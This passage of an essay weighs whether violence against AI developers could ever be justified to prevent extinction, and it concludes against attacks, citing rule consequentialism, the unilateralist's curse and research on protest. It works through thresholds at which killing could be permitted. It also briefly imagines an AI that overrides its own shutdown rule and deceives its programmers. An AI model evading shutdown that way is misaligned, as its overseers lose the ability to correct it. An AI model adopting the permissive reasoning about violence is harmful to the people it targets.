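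A threshold deontologist faces a second uncertainty. Even if extinction is bad enough to lift the constraint, an attack may fail to prevent it. One possible rule is to *discount* the harm by multiplying it by the chance that the act would avert it, and compare the result with the threshold. Another is to require *near-certainty* that the act would avert a harm above the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constraint against killing one innocent person gives way when the killing would save a million lives, and that near-certainty means a probability of at least 95%. The two rules then give these verdicts on killing one person to save eight billion:

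| Chance that the killing averts extinction | Expected lives saved | Discounting | Near-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 80,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 0.1% | 8 million | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 50% | 4 billion | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 99% | 7.92 billion | Permitted | Permitted |

The second row matters most for AI. Under the discounting rule, anyone whose death has more than a one-in-8,000 chance of saving humanity loses the protection of the constraint (1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1/8,000). If future generations made the stakes a thousand times larger, the threshold would fall to one in eight million. Leaders of nuclear states, scientists who study dangerous viruses, and a safety campaigner whose success would slow down a careful company might then lose protection. The constraint would protect very few people whom anyone connected with extinction.

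There are still reasons to favor discounting. People normally allow for uncertainty by multiplying an outcome's value by its probability, and the near-certainty rule has an awkward result in the third row, where it forbids an act with an even chance of saving everyone. Its 95% is also a second number that needs justifying. Tarsney notes that deontologists who aren't absolutists can use expected values, as the philosopher Seth Lazar does, but thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Lazar observes in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists have offered no systematic theory of how to decide under doubt. Neither rule is supported well enough for an attacker to rely on it to kill someone.

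The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a stricter form of discounting, proposed by Alexander. He discounts good results both by the risk that they won't occur and by the risk that they will come about through using someone, because he thinks benefits obtained that way don't count at all. An attack meant to frighten other developers would use its victim to achieve its purpose, so on Alexander's view there would be no benefit to weigh against the harm, however many lives were at stake.

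Even someone who simply discounts the value of preventing extinction by the chance that an attack would prevent it has to subtract the chance that the attack would make extinction more likely. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to be confident that an attack would reduce the risk overall.

Both rules depend on what the attack would prevent. Threshold deontologists lift a constraint when the threatened harm is terrible and breaking the constraint would avert it. If an attack would not reduce the danger from AI, the threatened deaths of eight billion people justify it no more than the threatened death of one.

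### If one act were certain to save everyone

Suppose that killing one innocent person would certainly prevent human extinction and that nothing else would. An absolutist must say that the killing is wrong. In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, Huemer uses almost exactly this case to explain what belief in absolute rights involves. A threshold deontologist will say that the killing is permissible, and perhaps that it is a duty. Most threshold deontologists would add that the victim is still owed something, though nobody could give it to her.

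Unlike in most trolley examples, the victim here will die whatever anyone does, and some deontologists who set no threshold think this matters. They distinguish causing a death from hastening one that is about to happen anyway, and would permit killing one person in a lifeboat if everyone aboard would otherwise starve. Deontologists who object mainly to using people would forbid it. The distinction is most persuasive when the deaths are minutes away. If extinction were ten years off, the killer would be taking ten years of life that the victim had a right to.

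The absolutist's answer is very hard to accept here, because refusing to kill saves nobody, not even the person whose right it respects. An absolutist can say that she won't become a murderer even to prevent extinction, and that shows integrity, but everyone who dies as a result might reasonably wish she had cared less about her integrity. The threshold answer seems better, though where the threshold lies is still an unsolved problem.

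An opponent of violence who would permit killing one innocent person when it would certainly save everyone can't also say that killing an innocent person is wrong in every possible case. Mowshowitz holds that political violence would be immoral even if it worked. His position is strong if "worked" means that an attack delayed a product or changed a law. If it means that one death certainly saved everyone, he needs absolutism or a separate argument for refusing to make exceptions.

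But accepting a threshold commits a person to very little about real attacks. Cook, who defends threshold deontology in a thesis, describes the objection to absolutism as being about catastrophes that a violation could "only and certainly" prevent. A real attacker would have to know that AI will otherwise kill everyone, that this attack will prevent it, and that nothing else would. If the three are independent, he would need to be about 98.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of them all (0.983 × 0.983 × 0.983 ≈ 0.95). Someone who puts the danger at 50%, as Shapira roughly does, can't be more than 50% sure that any attack would avert it, so he falls short of near-certainty even if he is sure the attack would work.

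A threshold deontologist who prefers discounting can't dismiss the argument for violence so quickly, since she doesn't require certainty. If she were convinced that a particular killing would, on balance, cut the risk of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point, and that no gentler means would work as well, the killing would be permissible under the invented threshold of a million lives. Her opposition to attacks on AI developers therefore depends on evidence about what such attacks achieve.

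## Why fallible people may need a rule without exceptions

If the case against attacks rests on evidence, a would-be attacker has to weigh that evidence himself, and he may get it wrong. Fear, anger or eagerness to be the person who saved everyone can distort his estimate without his noticing. Some people who judge actions only by their results therefore conclude that nobody should decide case by case whether to use violence. They reject private violence even where it seems likely to do good, because they expect people who make exceptions to do more harm than people who don't.

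The proposed rule forbids private individuals from attacking others based on a prediction, but it allows them to fight off a gunman, whose intentions any witness could see.

### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky set out this argument in two essays from 2008. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* begins with revolutionaries, who often believe they are morally better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, and then become corrupt themselves, even if they never planned to. Yudkowsky suggests that people who seized power in the distant past left more descendants, so humans may have inherited a tendency to seize it along with a sincere belief that they are doing so for everyone's good. He calls a mind with this fault "corrupted hardware". People can't detect the fault by introspection, because a corrupted judgement feels the same as a sound one.

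If people can feel sure that they have found a justified exception both when they are right and when they are wrong, the feeling is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose, hypothetically, that people seriously contemplate a million killings, 100 of which would do more good than harm. Suppose also that the person contemplating each killing becomes convinced it is justified in 90% of the good cases and only 1% of the bad ones. Then 90 people would be convinced and right, and about 10,000 would be convinced and wrong. Less than 1% of the convinced people would be right, even though everyone in the example is a fairly good judge.

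The evolutionary explanation is speculative, and the essay doesn't test it. It also fits someone who seizes power better than someone who throws a firebomb and goes to prison. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people often find noble reasons for what they already want to do, and an attacker may already want revenge or a place in history.

Yudkowsky words the resulting rule to forbid murder even when it really *would* benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only murder that *seems* to benefit the tribe, people could reply that theirs really would. His wording sounds absurd coming from someone who cares about results, but he thinks any gentler wording would fail to stop the people the rule is meant for.

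The companion essay, *Ethical Injunctions*, defines such a rule, an *ethical injunction*, as one against ever doing something even if it is the right thing to do, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake. Yudkowsky compares exceptions to winning lottery tickets, which exist but don't justify buying a ticket, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will win. He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on selfishness. History may show that some kinds of act occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person deciding never considered. Even an unbiased attacker would therefore have to allow for consequences he hadn't foreseen.

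Yudkowsky argues against redoing the calculation with bias and unforeseen disasters included and then acting if the answer is still yes, because the same faulty mind would do the second calculation. He imagines programmers who build an AI with unfinished goals and give it a rule to shut down if it ever concludes that it should deceive them. If the AI could first reconsider whether shutting down was wise, the fault that led it towards deception would probably lead it to cancel the shutdown too. He also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for less strictness. If they were correcting honest errors, some of them should argue for more.

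This reply counts against an attacker's reasoning more than against moral reasoning in general, including the reasoning behind the injunction. Many people have tested the ban on murder over a long time, most of them when they had nobody in mind to kill, whereas an attacker makes his exception alone or among a few friends, with a victim already chosen.

### Choosing rules by their results

Philosophers had developed similar ideas long before. *Rule consequentialists* choose rules by their results and then judge acts by those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the full version, an act is wrong if the rules with the best consequences forbid it. In the partial version, an act is wrong if some alternative would have had better results, but people should still normally decide what to do by following rules.

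According to the encyclopedia, no serious philosopher now thinks that people should make every decision by calculating which act would do the most good. They usually lack the information, gathering it may take more effort than the decision is worth, and bias or haste leads them to miscalculate. Many philosophers add that people couldn't trust one another if everyone was ready to lie, steal or attack whenever they calculated that it would do the most good. An AI researcher could hardly meet with a campaigner who would kill him as soon as her estimate changed. The argument about trust is more controversial, since Peter Singer and David Lewis have argued that trust would survive.

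In *Moral Conflicts*, the British philosopher R. M. Hare (1978) proposes that we use *critical thinking* to choose simple principles, and then rely on those principles in daily life. Critical thinking is the method of an imagined archangel, who has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, and can work out the best act on every occasion. At the other extreme is the "prole", who can't think critically at all and has to take his principles from others. Everyone is a mixture of the two. One reason to rely on principles is that under stress we easily "cook" our thinking to suit ourselves. A liar in a tight spot, for instance, sees the benefit to himself clearly and overlooks most of the indirect harms.

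Hare compares moral principles to a habit of wearing a seat belt. In a few crashes a belt makes things worse, perhaps by trapping an unconscious driver in a burning car. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe crashes and increase it in 5%, the sensible policy is still to wear one every time. Hare complains that philosophers attack good principles by inventing similarly rare cases in which those principles give bad results.

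He also wants people to feel these principles deeply. If he smuggled a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lied to the guards, he would be sure that he was right but would still feel guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. On this view, a campaigner who is revolted by the thought of killing an engineer shouldn't treat her revulsion as squeamishness to overcome, because a good upbringing is meant to instill it.

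But Hare doesn't support an absolute ban. He says everyday principles have exceptions, and that when two of them conflict we must think critically. He discusses Bernard Williams's case of a man who can save nineteen innocent people by shooting a twentieth, and says a utilitarian can approve of the shooting while feeling "the greatest repugnance". McDonough (1992) objects in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that everyday rules conflict far more often than Hare supposes, so people would constantly have to return to calculation. Someone who believes she must prevent a catastrophe and must not kill already faces such a conflict. Hare can only advise her to know herself well enough to avoid becoming a "fallen archangel".

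| View | What makes a killing wrong | Whether a person may make an exception when the results look better |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule consequentialism | The rules with the best consequences forbid it | Only if those rules include the exception |
| Partial rule consequentialism | Some alternative would have had better results | Normally not |
| Hare | An archangel would reject it | Yes, if she can trust her own critical thinking |
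| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Its results | No, because her confidence is itself suspect |

### The unilateralist's curse

Even unbiased people can cause harm if each acts on her own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, so it goes ahead and changes the climate for everyone. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them, and harmful acts happen too often. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

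Take an act that would in fact do harm, and *n* well-meaning people who could each carry it out. Each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good, and so a probability 1 − *p* of getting it right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.5%, it rises quickly:

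| Number of people | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A thousand people who are each 99.5% reliable will almost certainly produce an attack.

The formula assumes that the attack would do harm, so it isn't evidence that attacks are harmful. If the attack would do good, having more potential attackers would make that good more likely.

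Independence is also a strong assumption, because people who fear AI read many of the same writers and may share the same mistakes. If the thousand people fell into ten groups whose members always judged alike, the chance of an attack would be only 4.9%, but if one group were convinced, a hundred people would be convinced together. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post that criticises the idea, imagines a large majority who all take their opinion from one guru and so count as little more than one opinion. Similarly, the approval of an attacker's friends is weak evidence for his plan if they all learned about AI from the same few essays.

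Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. Each can also correct her own estimate by asking what the act would be worth if hers were the most favourable estimate in the group, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below her own valuation. In their model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four agents should act only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. When neither remedy is practical, people can "comply in action, defy in thought" by keeping their own view but leaving the decision to existing laws, a vote, or their best guess at how a vote would go.

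These remedies all count against a private attack. An attacker can't circulate his plan for criticism without exposing it, so only sympathisers will review it. The law forbids the attack. If he imagines putting it to a vote, he should expect to lose, whether the voters are the people he wants to save or the campaigners who share his fear.

He might answer that AI developers are the real unilateralists. Armstrong (2016) gives this some support in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, where Armstrong argues that institutions often catch individual errors. For example, a chemist who has doubts about a promising malaria drug can still pass it on because she knows later trials will look for side effects. The curse matters most where no such protection exists, and Armstrong names future AI as an example. If companies disagree about whether superintelligence is safe, the most confident one may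 decide for everyone by building it. That is a good reason to take the decision away from individual companies, but a poor reason to give it to individual attackers, because no institution checks an attacker's judgment before people are hurt.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good, such as Oskar Schindler, who sheltered Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle seems to condemn Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that successes may be better remembered than failures, and that the curse can be real even if other pressures have made people too timid overall. The examples also mostly involve rescuing people or revealing the truth, so they give little reason to trust lone killers. One commenter tried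 to think of assassinations of important people and wished that none of those he came up with had happened.

### The same argument in other hands

A person who expects AI to save lives can argue for violence with the same reasoning as someone who wants to attack an AI company. In a 2023 manifesto quoted by Fortune (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". That isn't a call for violence. But a reader who agrees, and who estimates that AI would prevent a million deaths a year, might conclude that a campaigner who delays it by a year kills a million people. The reader could then argue that the campaigner has made herself liable to defensive force, that governments are too frightened to act, and that time is running out.

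People have already killed because of a similar argument about abortion. Paul Hill murdered an abortion doctor in Florida in 1994, and a judge sentenced him to death. Time's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?* described the reasoning behind such acts, which is that if abortion is murder on an enormous scale, killing a doctor looks like killing a guard at a death camp, and it may frighten other doctors into stopping. In First Things' *Killing Abortionists*, a symposium among religious conservatives, the political theorist Hadley Arkes asked what we should expect of someone who understood that clinics were destroying innocent lives.

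First Things' *Baby Talk* (1995) reports that the National Right to Life Committee "unequivocally" opposed the killing while still mourning the deaths of unborn children. Christianity Today's *Murder in Pensacola* admitted that it is easy to reason that an assassination is better than the loss of thousands of lives, but rejected that reasoning, arguing that Christians should be faithful rather than effective and should live under lawful authority.

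The abortion case also shows a gap in the practical argument against violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points out that opponents of abortion would see a law that leads to 1,000 fewer abortions a year as a solid achievement, whereas stopping 5% of AI research saves nobody if the rest goes on to kill everyone. So "it wouldn't work" may be a good answer to someone who wants to attack an AI company but a bad one to someone who wants to attack a clinic, because they may think that closing it for a month would save lives. Anyone who wants both people to refrain needs a reason that holds even when violence would achieve its aim.

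A rule against acting on such beliefs supplies one. If sincerely believing that others are causing mass death permits killing, it permits opponents of AI, opponents of delaying AI and opponents of abortion to kill. Each of them would prefer a rule that permits violence only to people whose beliefs are true. But people can follow that rule only by acting on what they think is true, so in practice it permits every sincere believer to kill.

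This doesn't show that the three beliefs are equally reasonable, and one of them may be correct. One attack also doesn't automatically cause others. A critic can ask why anyone should follow a rule just because it would be good if everyone did. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander gives the example of Ukraine, which shouldn't abolish its army even though the world would be better if every country did. He suggests that nobody should be the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine's enemies have already broken the norm of disarmament, but the norm against assassination still holds in most places. Alexander worries that people eager to break it will look for any sign that it has collapsed, and says that even a successful assassination of President Trump wouldn't entitle Republicans to retaliate.

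The case of the death-camp guard is harder, because few people would condemn a prisoner who killed one. Time answered that America is not Nazi Germany. On that answer, the ban applies only in societies where people can still oppose a wrong lawfully, and someone has to judge when a society no longer allows this. But most citizens can observe whether courts and elections still function, though not how one engineer's death would affect the future of AI.

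### Is this a real constraint?

A deontologist will say that these arguments protect people for the wrong reason, because an engineer has a right not to be killed however well her attackers can forecast. Yudkowsky, who calls his position "reflective consequentialism", doesn't think that moral prohibitions are right in themselves, and says he wouldn't recommend this one to a society of AIs whose estimates were reliable. His ban forbids human beings the same attacks as a side constraint based on the victim's rights, but it would lose its purpose if people stopped making these mistakes.

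Consequentialists also object that if only results matter, obeying a rule when breaking it would do more good looks like "rule worship", a criticism listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes a philosopher who finds such obedience "rather arbitrary". The objection is serious for full rule consequentialism, which calls the better act wrong, but the partial version avoids it. A driver can choose to wear a seat belt on every trip without believing that belts help in every crash, because she can't pick out the exceptions in advance.

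Another objection is that rule consequentialism collapses into case-by-case calculation, because we can improve any rule by adding exceptions. Hare agrees that rules of unlimited detail would lead to the same verdicts as judging each act by its results, but he thinks the rules we live by must be simple enough for people to learn. That requirement doesn't exclude "do not kill, except to save humanity", which is easy to learn. The reason to leave out the exception is that far more people would claim it than would be entitled to it.

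### Whether a bar should depend on what the actor believes

A 2026 forum post, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that a moral prohibition should take account of what a person thinks she is doing. A guest breaks a house rule by smashing a glass deliberately, for instance, but not by dropping one accidentally. In the post's main example, a rule could forbid someone to work for an AI company if she believes the company is likely to cause great harm, but critics who believe this shouldn't accuse an employee who doesn't of breaking the rule.

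One commenter on the post argued that rules exist to override people's conclusions, so a rule must also bind those who think it gives the wrong answer, or it can't coordinate people who disagree. Another argued that "thou shalt not kill" gets its strength from being short, and that qualifications about good reasons would make it useless to a community. The author replied that nobody really treats this as a ban on all killing. Drivers impose a small risk of death on others, and most people think the commandment forbids murder, which is intentional and unjustified.

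Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different beliefs. A rule can sensibly depend on whether someone who set fire to a house knew it was occupied, but if it depended on whether he thought the fire was justified, it would stop only people who already agreed that they shouldn't light it. Defining murder as *unjustified* killing brings this problem back, since an attacker who thinks he is defending humanity will deny that he is a murderer.

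### Someone who is sure of being the exception

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the exception never occurs. He considers answering trolley problems by saying that no human could ever be that certain, but dismisses this answer as a dodge. In *Ethical Injunctions* he recalls the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in 1944 to keep heavy water from Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman caught them on board but let them go because they said they were hiding from the Gestapo. The saboteurs considered warning him, decided that it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, yet says of the sabotage that he "can't say a word against it". He also says he doesn't know whether he can endorse injunctions that bind a person whatever that person knows.

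The saboteurs were soldiers acting under orders in a war, so they hadn't appointed themselves. Still, the story shows that he doesn't treat even a ban on killing innocent people as absolute. He argues that a person who feels sure shouldn't rely on that feeling. Someone who really was the exception would feel the same as thousands who weren't, and would have to refrain along with them, even though people would die as a result.

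Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the mistaken attackers would do. Hare says that in choosing a principle we must consider both how good or bad its effects are in each kind of case and how often such cases arise. With extinction at stake, even a rare case can matter enormously. Suppose 1,000 attackers each kill one person, convinced that this will lower the risk of extinction, and ten of them are right. If each of the ten lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points and each of the other 990 raises it by 0.001, the risk rises by 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 points, and a ban on all 1,000 attacks is plainly better. But if the 990 mistaken attacks leave the risk unchanged, the attacks kill 1,000 people and lower the risk by 0.1 points, which saves eight million lives in expectation. A strict consequentialist could then defend the ban only by pointing to other harms of comparable size, such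 as a general collapse of trust. The consequentialist case for a rule without exceptions is therefore much stronger if mistaken attacks make extinction more likely.

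## Would attacks stop AI development, or backfire?

People who say that attacking AI companies "wouldn't work" may mean that it would leave AI development much as it was, or that it would *backfire* by making a halt less likely. These claims need different evidence. An attacker who doesn't change AI development hurts someone for nothing and can't call the harm necessary, while one whose attack backfires also endangers everyone he hoped to save.

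### Replacing people, companies and sites

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that AI development would continue without any one leader, company or researcher. If Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, decided that the work was too dangerous and tried to close the laboratory, Yudkowsky expects that Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders ended all of its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government happened to ruin one company, its rivals would buy its chips, because the chip-maker Nvidia can't meet demand. Land for data centres is also plentiful. Yudkowsky also argues that no researcher holds a secret that others couldn't find. If the person about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

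As the head of a laboratory, Hassabis has far more power to close it than a stranger does. If even he could not stop AI development, an attacker who removed him would fail too. The argument shows that losing one person would not prevent superintelligence, though it might delay it by a few months, since a gifted researcher may bring a discovery forward.

Attacks that only partly succeeded would achieve little. In his comparison with abortion law, Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't even delay a catastrophe by 5%, because some steps in research have to follow others.

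Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is 60 months away and that the pace of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so quadrupling the researchers doubles the pace. If 5% of them left for good, the pace would fall to √0.95, or about 97.5%, of what it was, and superintelligence would take about 61.6 months instead of 60. If companies replaced them within three months, the delay would be about two days. An attack on one person would remove far less than 5% of the field.

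Yudkowsky concludes that a halt has to apply everywhere. A city can regulate cigarette smoke, which harms people nearby, but he thinks a product that could kill people on the other side of the planet should be regulated by treaty. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, a superintelligence built there could still kill everyone else.

### Whether an attack could buy time

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that a delay is worth having. Researchers might use the extra time to learn how to control a superintelligence, or governments might use it to agree on a halt. An attacker might also hope to slow down many more people than he hurts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that such a person may think developers are drawn by money and prestige and would lose interest if the work put their homes or lives at risk.

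Delaying AI helps only if people use the extra time well, and an attack may damage their efforts to do so. An attack that delayed superintelligence by one month but a treaty by two would leave the world worse off. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that China's government, which doesn't tolerate violence by private groups, would stop dealing with any movement associated with it. Governments could still negotiate a treaty with one another, but campaigners and scientists can help prepare such agreements, and an official can easily cancel a meeting with people whom newspapers have linked to a firebombing.

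Frightening events sometimes push governments into agreements. States built the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima, and strengthened it after the Cuban missile crisis. Those events showed governments how dangerous the weapons were, whereas an attack on an AI developer shows them only that the attacker is dangerous.

Intimidation might also drive out a company's internal critics first, because an employee who already doubts that the work is safe has less reason to stay than one who believes in it. *Rejecting Violence* adds that a climate of conflict would promote leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and confrontation. Nobody has tested either prediction, and fear might deter recruits of every kind. But frightened researchers could also move to an employer with better security, in which case AI development would not slow down.

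### How an attack could make things worse

*Rejecting Violence*, published before the April 2026 attacks, lists nearly twenty ways violence could increase the danger. The table groups the main ones and separates effects observed since April from those that are still forecasts.

| Route | What the forecast says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Critics use one attacker to dismiss every warning about AI | Observed in commentary; its effect on policy is a guess |
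| Secrecy and securitisation | Officials move decisions about AI into closed settings, and companies cancel outside audits | Predicted |
| Repression of lawful dissent | Campaigners face surveillance and lose access to banks, websites and venues | Predicted, though some commentators have told campaigners to stop voicing their fears |
| Closed ranks | Companies treat employees who raise concerns as security risks | Predicted |

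Stigma is the best supported of these. After the attack on Altman's home, articles in RealClearMarkets and the *Dossier* newsletter blamed the beliefs of the whole movement. Yudkowsky writes that violence has already harmed the cause, though he doesn't say how he would measure that. He also thinks some stigma is reasonable even when a group's leaders are innocent. If a faction faced no consequences for its supporters' violence, its leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. But if the stigma is too strong, a faction's enemies gain by provoking its unstable members or, as *Rejecting Violence* warns, by staging an attack and blaming it on the faction.

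One commenter on *Rejecting Violence* doubted that the damage would spread so far, arguing that environmental groups that destroy property have stayed distinct from the main climate movement and haven't done it much harm. But the public has had decades to learn that difference, and the movement against superintelligence is small and new. Within days of the attack, PauseAI had to explain why the accused man had posted on its forum.

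Public reaction wasn't uniformly hostile to the attack either. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, found that older commentators mostly expressed sympathy for Altman, while comments on Instagram and TikTok mostly cheered the attacker. Commenters are a poor sample of the public, so a Gallup poll that Roytburg cites is better evidence of the general mood. More than half of Generation Z Americans used AI regularly, but fewer than a fifth felt hopeful about it, about a third said it made them angry, and nearly half said it made them afraid. Gallup had released these results by the time her article appeared, four days after the attack, so they describe the mood at the time of the attack rather than its effect.

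*Securitisation* means treating a political question as a security threat, which usually gives defence and police agencies more say and the public less. *Rejecting Violence* predicts that politicians will avoid anyone connected with the cause and leave regulation to people who care little about catastrophic risk. California has since sued OpenAI on safety grounds over an incident in July, three months after the attack. The lawsuit is evidence against the broadest version of this prediction, but it doesn't show what officials would have done if nobody had thrown a firebomb.

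The forecast is about what companies might do in the name of security, such as classifying research and treating outsiders as threats. In November 2025, OpenAI ordered staff to shelter in place after callers reported threats by Kirchner, which shows how quickly a company can come to see an activist as a security threat. Executives who have faced threats will naturally want more guards too, but guards don't prevent an outside audit or silence a whistleblower. Better security might even reduce one danger by making a powerful AI system harder to steal.

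Repression could also lead to more violence, as *Beyond Misuse* warned. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy research organisation, offers a rough parallel in the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who first asked for negotiation and regulation. Some of them began to break machines only after those requests had repeatedly failed.

Forecasts from opponents of violence need some discounting. A commenter complained that people who favour terrorism are unlikely to correct an essay like *Rejecting Violence*, so its mistakes may remain. The writer conceded the point, and explained that making the best case for the other side might have looked like advocacy. Some of the predicted effects would also work against each other. The essay predicts that frightened leaders would speed up AI development and careful researchers would leave the field, but if enough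 researchers left, development would slow.

### Campaigns against governments

No study measures how attacks on AI developers affect AI policy. Researchers have instead studied revolutions, terrorist groups, riots, and how people in experiments react to reading about protests.

The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They defined a campaign as a lasting series of organised events with a common target and goal, so a single attack wouldn't count. They judged success by comparing what each group demanded with what it obtained. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. When governments cracked down, nonviolent campaigns were six times as likely to succeed as violent ones, according to a summary of the study that Stephan and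 Chenoweth published in 2009. Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019) reports that Chenoweth began the work believing in the strategic logic of armed resistance.

Stephan and Chenoweth explain the difference partly by participation. More people will join a strike or a boycott than an armed group, and a larger campaign puts more pressure on its opponent. Soldiers and officials are also more willing to change sides when the campaign isn't trying to kill them. A government can easily justify force against gunmen, but it may lose supporters if it shoots peaceful marchers. There are exceptions, such as in Northern Ireland, where harsh treatment by British forces won supporters for the violent Provisional IRA.

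Part of this reasoning applies to AI. Company employees resemble a regime's officials in that they can leave, speak to regulators or refuse to take part. They are more likely to do so if critics haven't threatened them.

The percentages carry over less well. People may turn to violence when peaceful methods look hopeless, in which case the violent campaigns in the data faced harder opponents. Suppose that the method made no difference at all, and that any campaign succeeded 60% of the time against a weak government and 20% against a strong one. If 82.5% of nonviolent campaigns and only 15% of violent ones faced weak governments, their success rates would still be 53% and 26%:

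- Nonviolent: 0.825 × 60% + 0.175 × 20% = 53%
- Violent: 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% = 26%

Selection could produce the whole gap only if the split were very lopsided, so it probably accounts for only some of it. The advantage of nonviolence has also shrunk. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that peaceful campaigns became less effective during the 2010s, partly because governments had learned to deal with them. All 323 campaigns tried to overthrow a government or free a territory. A movement that wants a democracy to regulate a technology has a different aim and many more lawful ways to pursue it.

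### Terrorist groups

Small, scattered groups may be hard for powerful states to destroy, but they seldom get what they want. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Together they achieved three of their 42 policy objectives (7%). Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed, whatever they demanded.

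One explanation, which Stephan and Chenoweth also use, is that people infer an opponent's aims from his actions. A public under attack concludes that the attackers want to destroy it and sees no point in making concessions. Someone who attacked AI developers to save humanity would likewise be judged by the attack rather than by his reasons. AI developers are also civilians, and attacks on civilians have the worst record.

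However, the State Department's list consists of organisations that American officials consider dangerous. It isn't a random sample of violent groups, and a group that won its struggle long ago might not appear on it. Other scholars think terrorism has sometimes worked, particularly in getting democracies to give up territory. Abrahms's figures are evidence that terrorism usually fails, but they don't show that it backfires, because he measured only whether groups reached their goals.

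### Riots that lost votes and riots that won them

The most detailed evidence that violence can backfire comes from *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020), a study of black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Wasow compared the presidential vote in counties that had a protest within 100 miles during the previous two years with the vote in those that didn't, using the Democratic share as a rough measure of support for civil rights. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

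Places where violence breaks out may differ from other places in ways that also affect how people vote, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of violence. People rioted in many cities in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, but rain kept some people off the streets, and rain in April shouldn't otherwise change a vote in November. Wasow estimated that violent protest reduced the Democrats' vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when the streets were quieter, had no detectable effect on the vote. Wasow then simulated the 1968 presidential election 10,000 times without the 137 violent protests that followed King's death. Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

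Newspaper coverage seems to have been part of the cause. Wasow collected about 275,000 front-page headlines and found that peaceful protest coincided with headlines about civil rights, and violent protest with headlines about riots. *Rejecting Violence* predicts that an attack over AI would similarly shift coverage from the technical argument to the crime.

*Do Protests Work?*, a review of the evidence by a writer who discloses a donation to PauseAI US, rates the quality of Wasow's finding on violence as medium and that of his finding on nonviolence as low, because only the first uses the weather. The weather method also has weaknesses. Neighbouring counties tend to get rain on the same day, so they aren't independent tests. A similar study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed one of its own checks, because rain a month before the protests seemed to affect the election almost as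 much as rain during them. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos also cautions against applying Wasow's results to the present, since racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot helped the rioters' cause. The riot began after a jury acquitted four police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a black motorist, and more than 50 people died. About a month later, Californians voted on money for public schools, which many people saw as a way to help poor black neighbourhoods. The researchers measured how support for school spending had changed since a similar vote in 1990, and subtracted the change in support for university spending. By this measure, support rose by 4.9 percentage points in the Los Angeles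 basin. It rose by about 7 points among black voters and 3 among white voters, and most near where the riot began. The rest of California showed almost no change. In their summary for The Monkey Cage, *Will the violent Yellow Vest protests backfire?* (2018), the researchers attribute the shift to the many people who registered to vote just after the riot.

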